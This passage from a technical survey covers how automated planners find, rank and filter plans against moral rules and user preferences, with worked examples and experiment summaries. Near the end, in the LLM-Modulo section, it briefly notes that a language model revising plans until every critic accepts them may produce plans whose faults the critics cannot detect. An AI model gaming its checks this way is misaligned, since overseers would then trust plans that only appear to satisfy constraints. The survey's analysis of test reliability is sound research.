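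C wins under Copeland's method, a voting rule that Hayashi and colleagues mention for criteria of equal priority. The method compares the plans in pairs, and the plan that scores higher on more criteria wins each comparison. C beats A on privacy and speed, and it beats B on safety and speed, so it wins both comparisons by two criteria to one.

Each method needs different information. A weighted sum needs scores on comparable scales and an exchange rate between criteria, such as privacy and safety. In this example, B wins if safety has less than five times the weight of each other criterion, and A wins if it has more. C doesn't win at any safety weight. Strict priority needs no exchange rate, but it lets one point of safety outweigh eight points of privacy. Copeland's method needs only the order of the plans on each criterion, so it treats B's seven-point lead on privacy the same as C's one-point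 lead on speed.

Another drawback of voting is that the choice between two plans can depend on whether a third is on the list. Suppose three criteria rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, so all three tie. If k is too small for the list to include Z, X wins. If Z is illegal, the legal checker should remove it before the vote, as it does in Hayashi's system. With strict priority or a weighted sum of fixed scores, adding or removing Z never changes the order of X and Y.

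### Values that apply to the whole plan

In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), Grandi, Lorini and Parker write values as formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A value can concern the end of a plan or everything that happens along the way. The modeller sorts the values into priority levels, each of which may contain several values.

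In their example, a robot shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. There are three levels:

1. Adam has at least one toy at the end, and so does Beth (two separate values).
2. Nobody ever takes a toy away from somebody else.
3. Both children have the same number of toys at the end.

If the robot has two toys, it can give one to each child and satisfy every value. If it has only one, the values conflict:

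| Value | Give the toy to Beth | Keep the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam has a toy | no | no |
| Beth has a toy | yes | no |
| Nobody takes a toy | yes | yes |
| Equal numbers | no | yes |

Giving the toy away is better because it satisfies a value on the top level that keeping it doesn't. If the modeller swaps levels 1 and 3 and changes nothing else, the robot should keep the toy so that both children have nothing.

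Grandi and colleagues offer two ways to compare plans on a level. The first is inclusion, which ranks one plan above another if it satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. By this rule, giving the toy to Adam and giving it to Beth are incomparable, because each satisfies a value that the other doesn't. The second counts satisfied values, which makes these two plans equally good. Counting makes all plans comparable, but it treats values on the same level as interchangeable.

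A computer can compare two such plans in polynomial time. Checking that no better plan exists, even up to a fixed length, is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning itself can be. Sorting a top-k list by these values is therefore easy, but the first plan on the sorted list may still be far from the best plan available.

Similar languages exist for personal tastes. In *Specifying and computing preferred plans*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2011) proposed one that lets users state preferences over plans without giving numbers.

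### When moral theories conflict

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) look for a compromise between whole moral theories when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. They therefore compare policies, which state what to do in each situation that may arise, instead of fixed lists of actions.

Their method follows a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. One imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether it still seems defensible. A theory objects to an outcome of a policy if two things are true:

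- another policy could have led to an outcome that the theory considers better;
- the theory already favoured that other policy when the agent made the decision.

Because of the second condition, bad luck alone is not grounds for an objection. The program then adds up the probabilities of the outcomes to which objections are raised, counting an outcome once for each theory that gives grounds for an objection, and chooses the policy with the lowest total.

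One example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The example uses two moral theories, a utilitarian one that counts each death as −10 and another that forbids any theft.

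| | Wait | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −8.4 | −5 |
| Utilitarian objections | 0.84 (Hal dies) | 0 |
| Objections to theft | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.84 | 1 |

If the theories have equal priority, Hal should wait. If the utilitarian theory has priority, its preference for stealing blocks the objection to theft, and Hal should steal.

The totals depend on how likely an objection is, not on how much is at stake. If a thousand people needed the insulin and shared Hal's fate, the utilitarian objection would still count for 0.84 and the objection to theft for 1. A theory with an absolute ban can therefore outweigh one that compares harms, however large the harm. Kolker and colleagues allow users to rank one theory above another, but then the lower theory counts only if the higher one rates the plans equally.

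The verdict also changes with the details of the model. In a larger version, Hal can be caught on the way, search Carla's house and leave money for her. With Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban on theft as three theories of equal priority, the program selects a policy of stealing, with a total of 0.237. One likely reason is that Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. He often dies before he can steal any, and few of the possible outcomes violate the ban.

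This program also generates candidates and then ranks them, but it chooses the candidates by moral considerations rather than cost. It discards a policy only if another is better on at least one consideration and no worse on the rest. In the larger version, this left eight candidates, and the program took less than a tenth of a second. But Kolker and colleagues expect its running time to grow exponentially, and they recommend it only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

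### Plans for a user with unknown preferences

The rankings so far assume that somebody has stated the values and their order. In *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012) consider users who haven't. They aim for a set of plans that is as likely as possible to include one the user likes, and they keep it small because users probably can't look through a large one.

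If the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences, it looks for k plans that are all at least a distance d from one another. This assumes that the user is less likely to feel the same about plans that differ. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), a preprint of the same work, illustrates why this helps. Suppose a user ranks five plans on three levels, with two at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom. One of the two possible pairs from the same level includes a top plan, compared with six of the eight pairs from different levels.

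The planner can measure the distance between plans by comparing their actions, their states, or how one action enables another. In the preprint's experiments, differences in actions were the hardest to achieve, but sets of plans with different actions usually differed at least as much by the other two measures. The reverse was not true, so requiring different actions is the safest choice if nobody knows which kind of difference the user cares about.

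### The expected value of a set

Users may know that time matters more to them than money, but not by how much. Nguyen and colleagues represent this by an unknown weight w between 0 and 1, so that a plan has the value

V = w × time + (1 − w) × cost,

where lower is better. The planner doesn't know w, but it has a probability distribution h(w). Without any information, it can treat all weights as equally likely.

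For each possible w, the user would choose the plan in the set with the lowest V. Averaging that lowest V over all weights gives the set's expected value to the user:

∫ h(w) × (lowest V in the set for w) dw, from w = 0 to w = 1.

The preprint has an example with seven plans:

| Plan | Time | Cost | Best choice if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4 | 25 | above 0.77 |
| p2 | 6 | 22 | never |
| p3 | 7 | 15 | between 0.67 and 0.77 |
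| p4 | 8 | 20 | never |
| p5 | 10 | 12 | never |
| p6 | 11 | 14 | never |
| p7 | 12 | 5 | below 0.67 |

If all weights are equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Set | Expected value (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| p7 | 8.50 |
| p5, p6, p7 (the three cheapest) | 8.28 |
| p1, p7 | 7.36 |
| p1, p3, p7 | 7.32 |

Showing users the three cheapest plans is hardly better than showing only the cheapest. Showing p1 and p7 is much better, but p1 is the most expensive of the seven plans, so a top-k list would include it only with k = 7. A list of the cheapest plans is therefore a poor selection for users who differ mainly in how they value time and money.

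The measure depends on the assumption that users add up weighted time and cost. A user who wants the cheapest plan that takes no more than 10 units of time would choose p5. But p5 isn't the best choice for any w, so adding it to p1, p3 and p7 doesn't improve the set's expected value.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two main ways of finding good sets of plans. The first, sampling, draws several weights at random and looks for a good plan for each. It may find the same plan repeatedly, since p7 is best for two thirds of all weights, and it ignores which plans are already in the set. The second, a hybrid method, samples only three weights and then searches for plans that improve the set as a whole.

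They compared these methods with the planner LPG, which they ran in two settings that ignore the partial information about the user. One setting finds plans quickly, and the other looks for diverse plans. There were 60 problems about flights, deliveries and warehouses, with at most ten plans and ten minutes for each. With all weights equally likely, the new methods produced better sets in nearly every problem:

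| Method | Better than fast LPG | Better than diverse LPG |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 59 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Hybrid | 60 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

The hybrid method beat sampling in 37 of the 60 problems. It did worse in many of the large ones, where finding the first three plans used up most of the time.

These results show that even vague knowledge of a user's priorities is worth using. But no users took part, and the researchers scored the sets of plans with the same formula that the new methods are designed to optimize, so it's still unknown whether real users would be happier with the plans.

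### Learning from what users choose

A user's choice between two plans also reveals something about the weight w. Suppose a user of the seven-plan example prefers p3 to p7. Then

7w + 15(1 − w) < 12w + 5(1 − w),

which means that w is greater than 2/3. If all weights were equally likely before, p1 is now the best plan with a probability of 69%, and p3 with 31%. The planner should therefore show p1 next, even though the user has just chosen p3. If the user still prefers p3, w must be less than 10/13, or about 0.77, and p3 is the best of the seven plans. Two choices were enough.

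Choices can also reveal that the model is wrong. If the same user now prefers p5 to p3, w would have to be less than 0.5, which contradicts the first choice. The user may have made a mistake, or may care about something other than time and cost, such as whether a route has stairs. According to Nguyen and colleagues, decision-making researchers have had algorithms since 1986 for checking whether any set of weights fits a person's choices, and whether those choices already imply a preference between two other options.

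Some recommendation systems repeat this process, showing a few options, asking for criticism and adjusting their model until the user accepts one. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this suits planning, because producing each new option can take a lot of computation. The objection is weaker for a top-k planner, which can produce a long list once and reorder it after each round of criticism. But reordering can't add a plan such as p1 if the planner stopped before finding it.

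Because questions can also annoy people, *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) treats asking a question as an action with its own cost. The planner can schedule the question for when the answer becomes useful, and the resulting plan branches depending on the answer.

Suppose a tour guide can show a visitor either a park or a museum, and half of all visitors like the outdoors. The park is worth 10 to them and 2 to everyone else, while the museum is worth 4 to them and 8 to everyone else. If the guide doesn't ask what the visitor likes, either choice is worth 6 on average. Asking first raises the average to 9, so it is worthwhile if the asking itself takes away less than 3. If the museum is closed, the answer can't change the plan, so the guide shouldn't ask.

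Lindsay and colleagues designed this approach for robots that meet each person only a few times. A system that serves the same person for months can learn their preferences by observation instead. But people can choose only between the plans they see. If a planner always shows the lowest-cost plans, it may learn which of those someone prefers, but not whether they would accept a higher cost for a faster plan.

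## When is filtering better than building the criterion into the search?

One can apply a criterion that the planning task leaves out either by generating plans and testing them, or by building the criterion into the task or the search so that the planner never returns an unacceptable plan. The choice depends mainly on how many of the top-ranked plans fail the test and on whether anyone can write the criterion down.

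### Rules that forbid something

If an action is never allowed, the user can delete it from the task. Suppose the robot must not carry the ball through the doorway. A filter would reject every plan and never stop. If the user deletes *move* instead, SYM-K finds that the robot can only alternate between s0 and s1 and reports that no plan exists.

Many rules depend on what has happened before, such as "ring the bell before entering room B". Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the planning language PDDL so that users can write down rules about the course of a plan, including soft ones that a plan may break. Many planners can't read such rules, so researchers translate them into an ordinary planning task. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, do this for robots in four steps:

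1. Turn each rule into an automaton, a small diagram of the stages a plan can be in. For the bell rule, the stages are "not yet rung", "rung" and "broken".
2. Add variables that record the current stage, and conditional effects that update them whenever the agent acts.
3. Add a token that is present at the start. Any action that breaks a rule deletes the token, and no action can bring it back.
4. Require the token in the goal, along with an acceptable final stage for every rule.

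A robot that moves without ringing the bell can still act, but it can no longer reach the goal.

One could instead add preconditions that make rule-breaking actions impossible, but this can multiply the number of actions. If each of ten rules allows an action under either of two conditions, the planner may need 2^10 = 1,024 copies of that action, one for each combination. In one of Zaman and Neary's robot environments, this approach ran out of memory at 15 rules, before the search began. With the token, each extra rule added only about 30 to 80 milliseconds to the translation.

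Zaman and Neary also compared their translation with six older ones on standard planning tasks with up to 128 rules. Theirs and three of the older ones solved all 30 test cases within three minutes each, while the other three solved between 15 and 22. The planner only had to find one plan, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rules would slow down a top-k planner. One complicated rule can be worse than many simple ones, because a rule's automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the rule's length.

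Many heuristics detect that the goal is out of reach once the token is gone. SYM-K has no heuristic, so its forward search may keep expanding states without the token. Its backward search avoids them because it starts from goal states that still have the token.

It is possible to translate constraints into the planning task and still search for several plans. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, translated tasks with constraints into ordinary tasks and then used SymK to find an optimal plan for each. Asking SymK for 50 plans instead would produce the 50 lowest-cost plans that satisfy the constraints.

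### Restricting the reconstruction

Speck and colleagues suggested restricting SYM-K's plan reconstruction, which leaves the task unchanged. They didn't test the idea in 2020, but the later planner SYM-K-LL applied it to one rule, that plans contain no loops, and outperformed a filter.

If the robot may not drop the ball in room A, only one of its 45 plans of cost 91 is acceptable. Filtering requires SYM-K to build all 45 plans, each with 91 actions, whereas a restricted reconstruction completes only the acceptable one.

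SYM-K builds plans from the end, so applying a rule during construction works best when the last few actions can already break it. If a rule requires an action, the planner may not detect that the action is missing until it reaches the start of the plan. The restriction also doesn't affect the forward search, so SYM-K can't use it to prove that a rule is impossible to satisfy. With the doorway rule, every branch would fail and SYM-K would still search forever.

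### Preferences as costs

Some criteria are soft goals, conditions that a plan may leave unmet at a penalty. In *Symbolic Search for Oversubscription Planning*, Speck and Katz (2021) cite a translation by Keyder and Geffner that lets ordinary planners handle soft goals. At the end of the plan, the agent must take one of two extra actions for each soft goal. One has zero cost but requires the condition to hold. The other is available when the condition doesn't hold, and its cost equals the penalty.

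Suppose we want the robot to put the ball down once in room A before it leaves. With a penalty of 3 for skipping this step, the shortest plan costs 3 + 3 = 6 and a plan with the extra drop costs 5, so the planner returns the plan with the drop. With a penalty of 1, the shortest plan costs 4, so the planner returns that one instead.

Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, developed a translation for soft rules about the whole course of a plan. Jedwabny and colleagues (2021), in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, showed how to translate a planning model with "ethical rules" into soft goals. These rules state preferences among morally relevant features of a plan and can represent several ethical theories.

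Penalties for unmet soft goals change the order in which a top-k planner returns plans. Filtering can miss a good but high-cost plan if it is too far down a list sorted by cost alone, and adding penalties to the other plans' costs can move it near the top. However, the user has to know how much extra cost satisfying each soft goal is worth. Penalties also add up, so many minor soft goals can outweigh a serious one. If ten minor soft goals have a penalty of 1 each, a soft goal that should always take priority over them needs a penalty of at least 11, and an even higher one if no saving in ordinary cost may outweigh it.

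### Doing as much good as possible on a budget

When cost and utility can't be measured in a common unit, oversubscription planning sets a limit on cost and looks for a plan whose final state has the highest utility within that limit. No goal is compulsory, so a plan with no actions is valid.

For example, suppose a rover has 10 units of battery power and can photograph three things:

| Photograph | Power | Value |
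|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4 | 5 |
| Dune | 5 | 6 |
| Crater | 7 | 9 |

The best choice is to photograph the rock and the dune, which takes 9 units of power and has a value of 11. It uses the most power of the five selections within the limit, counting the one with no photographs, so a planner that listed them from least to most power would reach it last.

Speck and Katz adapted symbolic search to oversubscription planning. Their planner expands sets of states in order of cost, records the best utility found so far, and stops when it reaches the cost limit or a state with the highest possible utility. They tested it on 1,667 tasks with four cost limits each. It solved 3,929 of the 6,668 cases, compared with 3,524 for the best planner that searched state by state. This makes oversubscription planning a practical alternative when a test requires the best final state, as the utilitarian principle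 does. It needs its own planner because, according to Speck and Katz, an oversubscription task has no simple translation into an ordinary task with a single cost function.

### A puzzle with a cat and a train

The remaining option is to steer the search away from plans that currently look bad. For his master's project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger compared this approach with checking plans at the end. He used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares, and added a cat and a railway line. The player kills the cat by stepping onto its square or pushing a crate onto it, and a passing train crashes if a crate is on the track. Plans had to satisfy the do-no-harm principle, which forbids harms the agent could have avoided by leaving out part of the plan.

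Benninger added a moral penalty to the sum of past and estimated cost by which A* orders states:

f = g + w × m + h.

Here m is the number of harms and w is a weight. He tried five versions:

- The *full penalty* counts the harms in the current state that a shortened version of the plan would have avoided.
- The *quick penalty* stops counting at the first avoidable harm.
- The *recursive penalty* reuses the shortened plans from the previous step.
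- The *approximate penalty* counts all harms, whether or not the player caused them.
- *Checking only* uses no penalty. It searches as usual and tests each goal candidate, a path that reaches the goal.

The versions with a penalty also test their goal candidates, because a penalty only delays bad plans. The table gives search times in seconds with an informed heuristic called FF:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
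|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest plan | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the permissible plan found | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Full penalty | 0.43 | 0.77 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Quick penalty | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.25 | over 3,600 |
| Recursive penalty | 5.22 | 0.31 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Approximate penalty | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 775 |
| Checking only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 809 |

In Problem 3, the shortest plan kills the cat, and a harmless plan needs 17 more actions. Checking 1,778 goal candidates still took only 0.63 seconds. Bad candidates were rejected quickly because the test first simulates the version of the plan in which the player does nothing. The cat survives in that version, so one simulation is enough to reject the candidate. The accepted plan was just as easy to test, since a final state without harm passes immediately.

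Problem 4 adds an unavoidable train crash to the same map. Every final state then contains a harm, so before accepting a plan with 22 actions, the program has to simulate all 2^22 = 4,194,304 versions of it. This final test probably took most of the 809 seconds that checking needed to go through 5,619 candidates, since the approximate penalty reached only one goal candidate and still took 775 seconds. The full, quick and recursive penalties timed out because they run such tests during the search as well. Benninger calculates that even with a perfect heuristic, the quick penalty would have to simulate 8,388,606 shortened plans to reach the solution.

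The informed heuristic didn't help checking in Problem 3. Without guidance, the search tested 1,638 candidates and took 0.22 seconds. The heuristic doesn't take harm into account, so it keeps leading the search towards the short cut over the cat.

### What the puzzles leave open

Four hand-made puzzles from one domain can't show which approach is better in general. In all four, the player can avoid every avoidable harm by doing nothing, which makes bad plans unusually easy to reject. Suppose instead that a crate is already on the track, and the player pushes it off and then back on before the train comes. The train crashes whether the player does nothing or carries out the whole plan. Rejecting this plan requires finding the version that leaves out only the second push. Benninger also used different weights for different penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how harms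 are counted.

The experiment also left out the simplest alternative, adding "the cat is alive" to the goal. In Problems 3 and 4, the cat's death is the only harm the player can avoid, so an ordinary planner with that goal would avoid it without any penalty or moral test.

Benninger's goal candidates come from a single A* search, which normally keeps only one path to each state, whereas a top-k planner has to list every path. Once the player in Problem 3 has killed the cat and delivered the crate at a cost of 5, it can wait or step back and forth. These two options at each step already give at least 2^17 − 1 = 131,071 plans that cost between 5 and 21. The cat is dead in all of them, and a top-k planner would have to return every one before it reached a harmless plan of cost 22. Excluding loops wouldn't help, because the puzzle has a clock, so every step leads to a new state.

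Keeping only one path to each state also has a disadvantage, because two plans can end in the same state even though the do-no-harm principle permits only one of them. Suppose the toddler from the earlier example reaches the gate after two minutes. One robot closes the gate, opens it and closes it again. Another waits for two minutes and then closes it. Both plans end with a closed gate and a toddler on the road, but only the first robot caused the harm. A search that keeps only the first plan would miss the permissible one, whereas a top-k planner would eventually list both.

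### How to choose

A rough calculation shows when filtering saves time. Suppose a top-k planner needs g seconds to produce each plan, the test takes t seconds, and the first acceptable plan is number N on the list. If building in the criterion would add D seconds to the search, filtering is faster when

N × (g + t) < D.

Suppose producing a plan takes a millisecond, testing it takes ten, and building the criterion into the search would add a minute. Filtering is then faster if an acceptable plan appears among the first 5,454. If about one plan in a hundred passes, filtering takes roughly a second. On the cat puzzle, filtering would take at least 24 minutes.

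If a person has to judge the plans, D should include the time needed to write the rule. If writing it takes an hour and judging each plan takes 30 seconds, filtering is quicker for up to about 120 plans, but the rule can also save time on later tasks.

Nobody knows N beforehand, though the counting tool by Speck and colleagues can give a rough idea of it if the criterion is a logical condition. A user who can state the condition that precisely can probably also build it into the task, and has good reason to if only a small share of plans is acceptable.

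How much of a plan the criterion depends on determines which method is suitable:

| Criterion | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| An action is never allowed | delete the action |
| A state is never allowed, or actions must come in a certain order | translate the rule into the task |
| A condition is desirable and has a known price | soft goal |
| The final state should be as good as possible within a budget | oversubscription planning |
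| The verdict depends on what would have happened without parts of the plan | test finished plans |
| Only a person can judge the plan | show the person several plans |

It isn't always clear whether a criterion can be written down. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that could take an unauthorised short cut. The short cut may be right if a passenger urgently needs a doctor but wrong on a leisure trip, although the same principle of doing good applies to both.

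In their prototype, a language model proposes specific rules for the situation. The user corrects the rules and rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5. The language model then turns the rules into code, which a method by Jedwabny converts into action costs for an ordinary planner. In an earlier evaluation with a now-dated model, code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. Even when generation succeeds, the code can express a bad rule, so the user also checks the code. The prototype saves some of the work of writing rules, but the user still has to judge whether they are good.

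One can often build the simple parts of a criterion into the search and test the rest afterwards. This still finds the best acceptable plan, as long as the built-in rules exclude only plans that the later test would reject anyway. A traveller who refuses to change trains more than once can safely put that limit into the task and judge the remaining routes by eye. Adding "the cat is alive" to the goal is riskier, because the do-no-harm principle permits some plans in which the cat dies through no fault of the player. The planner might then return a worse plan than necessary, or none at all. If a built-in rule is too weak, the later test only has more plans to reject.

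## What if the test, the model or the source of the plans is unreliable?

The first accepted plan is certain to be the lowest-cost acceptable one only if the test never makes a mistake. Even if the test wrongly passes only one bad plan in a thousand, the chance that it accepts one grows as it checks more bad plans.

### How small errors add up

Suppose n unacceptable plans come before the first acceptable one, and the test wrongly passes each of them with probability e, independently of the others. By the same calculation as for the chance of finding an acceptable plan, a bad plan gets through first with probability

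1 − (1 − e)^n.

In Benninger's puzzle with the cat and the train, one search had to reject 1,777 plans before it reached a harmless one. With an error rate of 0.1%, a bad plan would get through first about 83% of the time:

| Bad plans before the first good one | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,777 | over 99.9% | 83% | 16% |

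To keep the risk below 5% in the puzzle, the test could wrongly pass only about one bad plan in 35,000. Wrongly rejecting a good plan is usually less serious, because the search then continues to a later plan. That plan may cost more, and the test may have to reject more bad plans before the search reaches it.

The independence assumption is again doubtful, because top-ranked plans often resemble one another. Suppose the 1,777 bad plans fall into 20 families, and the test is either right about every plan in a family or wrong about all of them. At the same 0.1% error rate, the risk is only 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If all the plans belong to one family, it is 0.1%.

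For a given average error rate, correlated errors make a failure less likely, but when the test fails, it fails on every plan of that kind. For example, if a programmer forgot to count the cat's death as a harm, the test passes the first plan that kills the cat, and running it again gives the same result.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent tests with error rates of 0.1% both pass a given bad plan one time in a million, which reduces the risk in the puzzle from 83% to about 0.2%. If the second test instead passes half of the bad plans that the first wrongly passes, the risk is still 59%.

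The second test can be slow, because it only has to be run on plans that pass the first. On average, 1.8 of the 1,777 bad plans would pass. A person who checked every plan that passed would therefore expect to read about three plans to find the good one, instead of 1,778.

Establishing that an error rate is this low takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a test wrongly passes fewer than 0.1% of bad plans, somebody would have to run it on 2,995 independently chosen bad plans without a mistake. The sample should also resemble the plans the planner will produce. A test that does well on random bad plans may do badly on the cheapest ones, because these often save money by skipping the same precaution.

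### A wrong test and a missing fact

Better testing can't make up for a fact the model leaves out. Suppose two flats are identical, except that one has a white rug on the shortest route between two rooms. A robot has to push a dirty box from one room to the other. If the planning model doesn't include rugs, both flats have the same planning task. The planner returns the same list of plans for both, and a test that uses only the model and the plan gives the same results, so even a carefully programmed test can't detect the harm to the rug.

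Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, distinguish several ways in which a plan can have unwanted side effects. Three of them call for different remedies, as the example of a robot that may knock over a vase shows:

| What is wrong | Can a test of the finished plan detect the harm? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows the vase breaking, but the goal doesn't mention the vase | yes, if the test counts a broken vase as a harm | extend the test or the goal |
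| The model has a variable for the vase, but wrongly predicts that it stays intact | no | correct the action's effects |
| The model has no variable for the vase | no | add the variable |

They expect the first problem to become more common as programs learn planning models from data. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about which facts matter, whereas someone who receives a learned model may not know which facts it contains. But a learned model may also include facts that nobody would have thought to add.

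A planner can use such facts even if the goal leaves them out. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot truck that has to reach a factory but leaks oil, which blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The goal mentions only the factory. Because the model records which places are oily, the planner can penalize a plan for every goal that the animals can no longer reach. It may then be worth stopping to clean up some of the oil.

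People can sometimes make up for a missing variable because they know things that the model omits. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out that a user who chooses from a varied set of plans might avoid a side effect that the model can't express. For example, the owner of the flat can see that one route crosses the rug. This is an advantage of showing people several plans, but it takes effort, and it works only if the list contains a route around the rug and the user notices the difference.

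### Learning about side effects from feedback

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) studied what a robot can do when its model describes the task correctly but omits the side effects. In one simulation, a robot pushes a box across a 15 × 15 grid as quickly as possible. Pushing it over one kind of surface carries a penalty of 5, and over another a penalty of 10, but the robot doesn't know this at first. In a second simulation, a car saves time by driving fast but may splash pedestrians when it goes through puddles.

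Their method has three steps:

1. The robot collects feedback. It may ask whether particular actions are acceptable, let somebody correct it as it moves, watch demonstrations, or try actions in a simulator that reports the penalties.
2. A learning program uses this feedback to predict the penalty for actions in situations that the robot hasn't asked about.
3. The robot plans again. Its original task still has priority, but it may accept a limited loss of speed, called slack, in order to reduce the penalty.

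The program finds how much slack is needed by forbidding all actions known to be harmful and measuring how much this raises the expected cost of the task. When the robot could avoid the harm altogether, the increase was typically no more than 15%.

Corrections needed the least feedback. Asking about 500 randomly chosen actions also reduced the penalties considerably, whether the answers gave the exact penalty or only identified harmful actions. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because the robot learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

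All this assumed that the robot could detect what made an action harmful. When the researchers removed the type of surface from the robot's learning data, the data showed only whether it was pushing the box. Pushing was then sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless for no reason the robot could detect, and the robot became worse at avoiding the penalties. The same happened to the car when it no longer had information about puddles and pedestrians, and more feedback would do little to make up for such missing information.

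The researchers also tried changing the room instead of the robot's model. A simulated helper looked at examples of the robot's routes and chose among 24 changes, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner. After seeing at most five routes, the helper found a change that prevented the harm. In the same experiment, learning from feedback failed because the robot lacked the relevant information and wasn't allowed any loss of speed. Changing the room can work even when no route avoids the rug because it covers the whole floor.

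These small simulations covered harms that are unpleasant but not catastrophic, and they assumed correct feedback. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) later let the robot choose which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, taking into account how much effort it takes the person to answer. They tested this in four more simulations and also assumed that people answer immediately and accurately.

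None of this used a top-k planner, and a harmless plan that costs only 15% more can still be very far down the list. An open 15 × 15 grid has 40,116,600 shortest routes between opposite corners. If all of them cross the rug, a top-k planner has to return every one before it reaches a longer route that avoids the rug. Once the robot has learned the penalties, adding them to the action costs makes more sense than using them to filter a list of plans.

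### When a language model proposes the plans

Large language models can also supply the candidate plans. A user can describe the problem in ordinary language and request a plan several times, and the answers may differ because the model's output is partly random. These plans have none of the guarantees of top-k planning. They may not work, they aren't sorted by cost, and lower-cost plans may be missing.

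In the robot task, for example, a language model might first generate a plan of cost 7 and then ⟨move, drop⟩, which is impossible because the robot isn't holding the ball. A validator, a program that checks a plan action by action against the planning task, would reject the second plan. But it can't detect that plans of cost 3 and 5 are missing.

Suppose a particular plan has a 1% chance of appearing each time the user asks. After 50 independent attempts, there is still a 61% chance that it hasn't appeared. If its chance of appearing is zero, no number of attempts will produce it. So if every sampled plan fails the later test, the user still can't tell whether an acceptable plan exists or what it would cost.

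An ordinary planner can restore part of the guarantee. If an optimal planner finds that the cheapest plan costs 20, and a sampled plan of cost 20 passes a correct test, then no acceptable plan is cheaper. If the sampled plan costs 22, we would still have to check that no plan costing 20 or 21 is acceptable.

Sampling plans from a language model may have an advantage when the acceptable plans rank low. A top-k planner has to find all the higher-ranked plans first, whereas a user can tell a language model not to harm the cat. The model may then suggest a harmless plan straight away, but it may also ignore the instruction.

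### The LLM-Modulo proposal

The idea of pairing a language model with separate tests comes from *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). They argued that language models could neither plan nor check their own plans reliably, but were good at making suggestions. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the language model suggests a plan and external critics check it. A critic may be a validator, a person, or a program that checks one particular constraint.

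Unlike a simple filter, the critics can return a description of the errors to the language model so that it can generate another plan. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a travel-planning version that repeats this process until all the critics accept the plan or ten rounds have passed. Any guarantee comes from the critics. If they are correct, an accepted plan satisfies every constraint they check, but it may not be the cheapest such plan.

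Feedback also makes the independence assumption less plausible. A language model that keeps revising its plan until it passes every critic may end up with a plan whose faults the critics can't detect.

Since then, language models have become much better at planning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave them 360 new tasks from eight competition domains, some of which needed plans of over 1,000 actions. The language models had no access to other software, and a validator called VAL checked every plan. In a second run, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, so that words such as "truck" gave no hints:

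| | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best ordinary planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | not solved in any case |

The results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains even with random names, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, though, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed.

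Language models can now solve some planning tasks, but they still offer no guarantees. Corrêa and colleagues knew of no method that relies on a language model alone and guarantees the lowest-cost plan. They counted a task as solved after one valid plan, whatever its cost, so their results don't show how varied or costly a sample of 50 plans would be. The language models also needed far more computing power than the ordinary planners, which often took seconds on a single processor.

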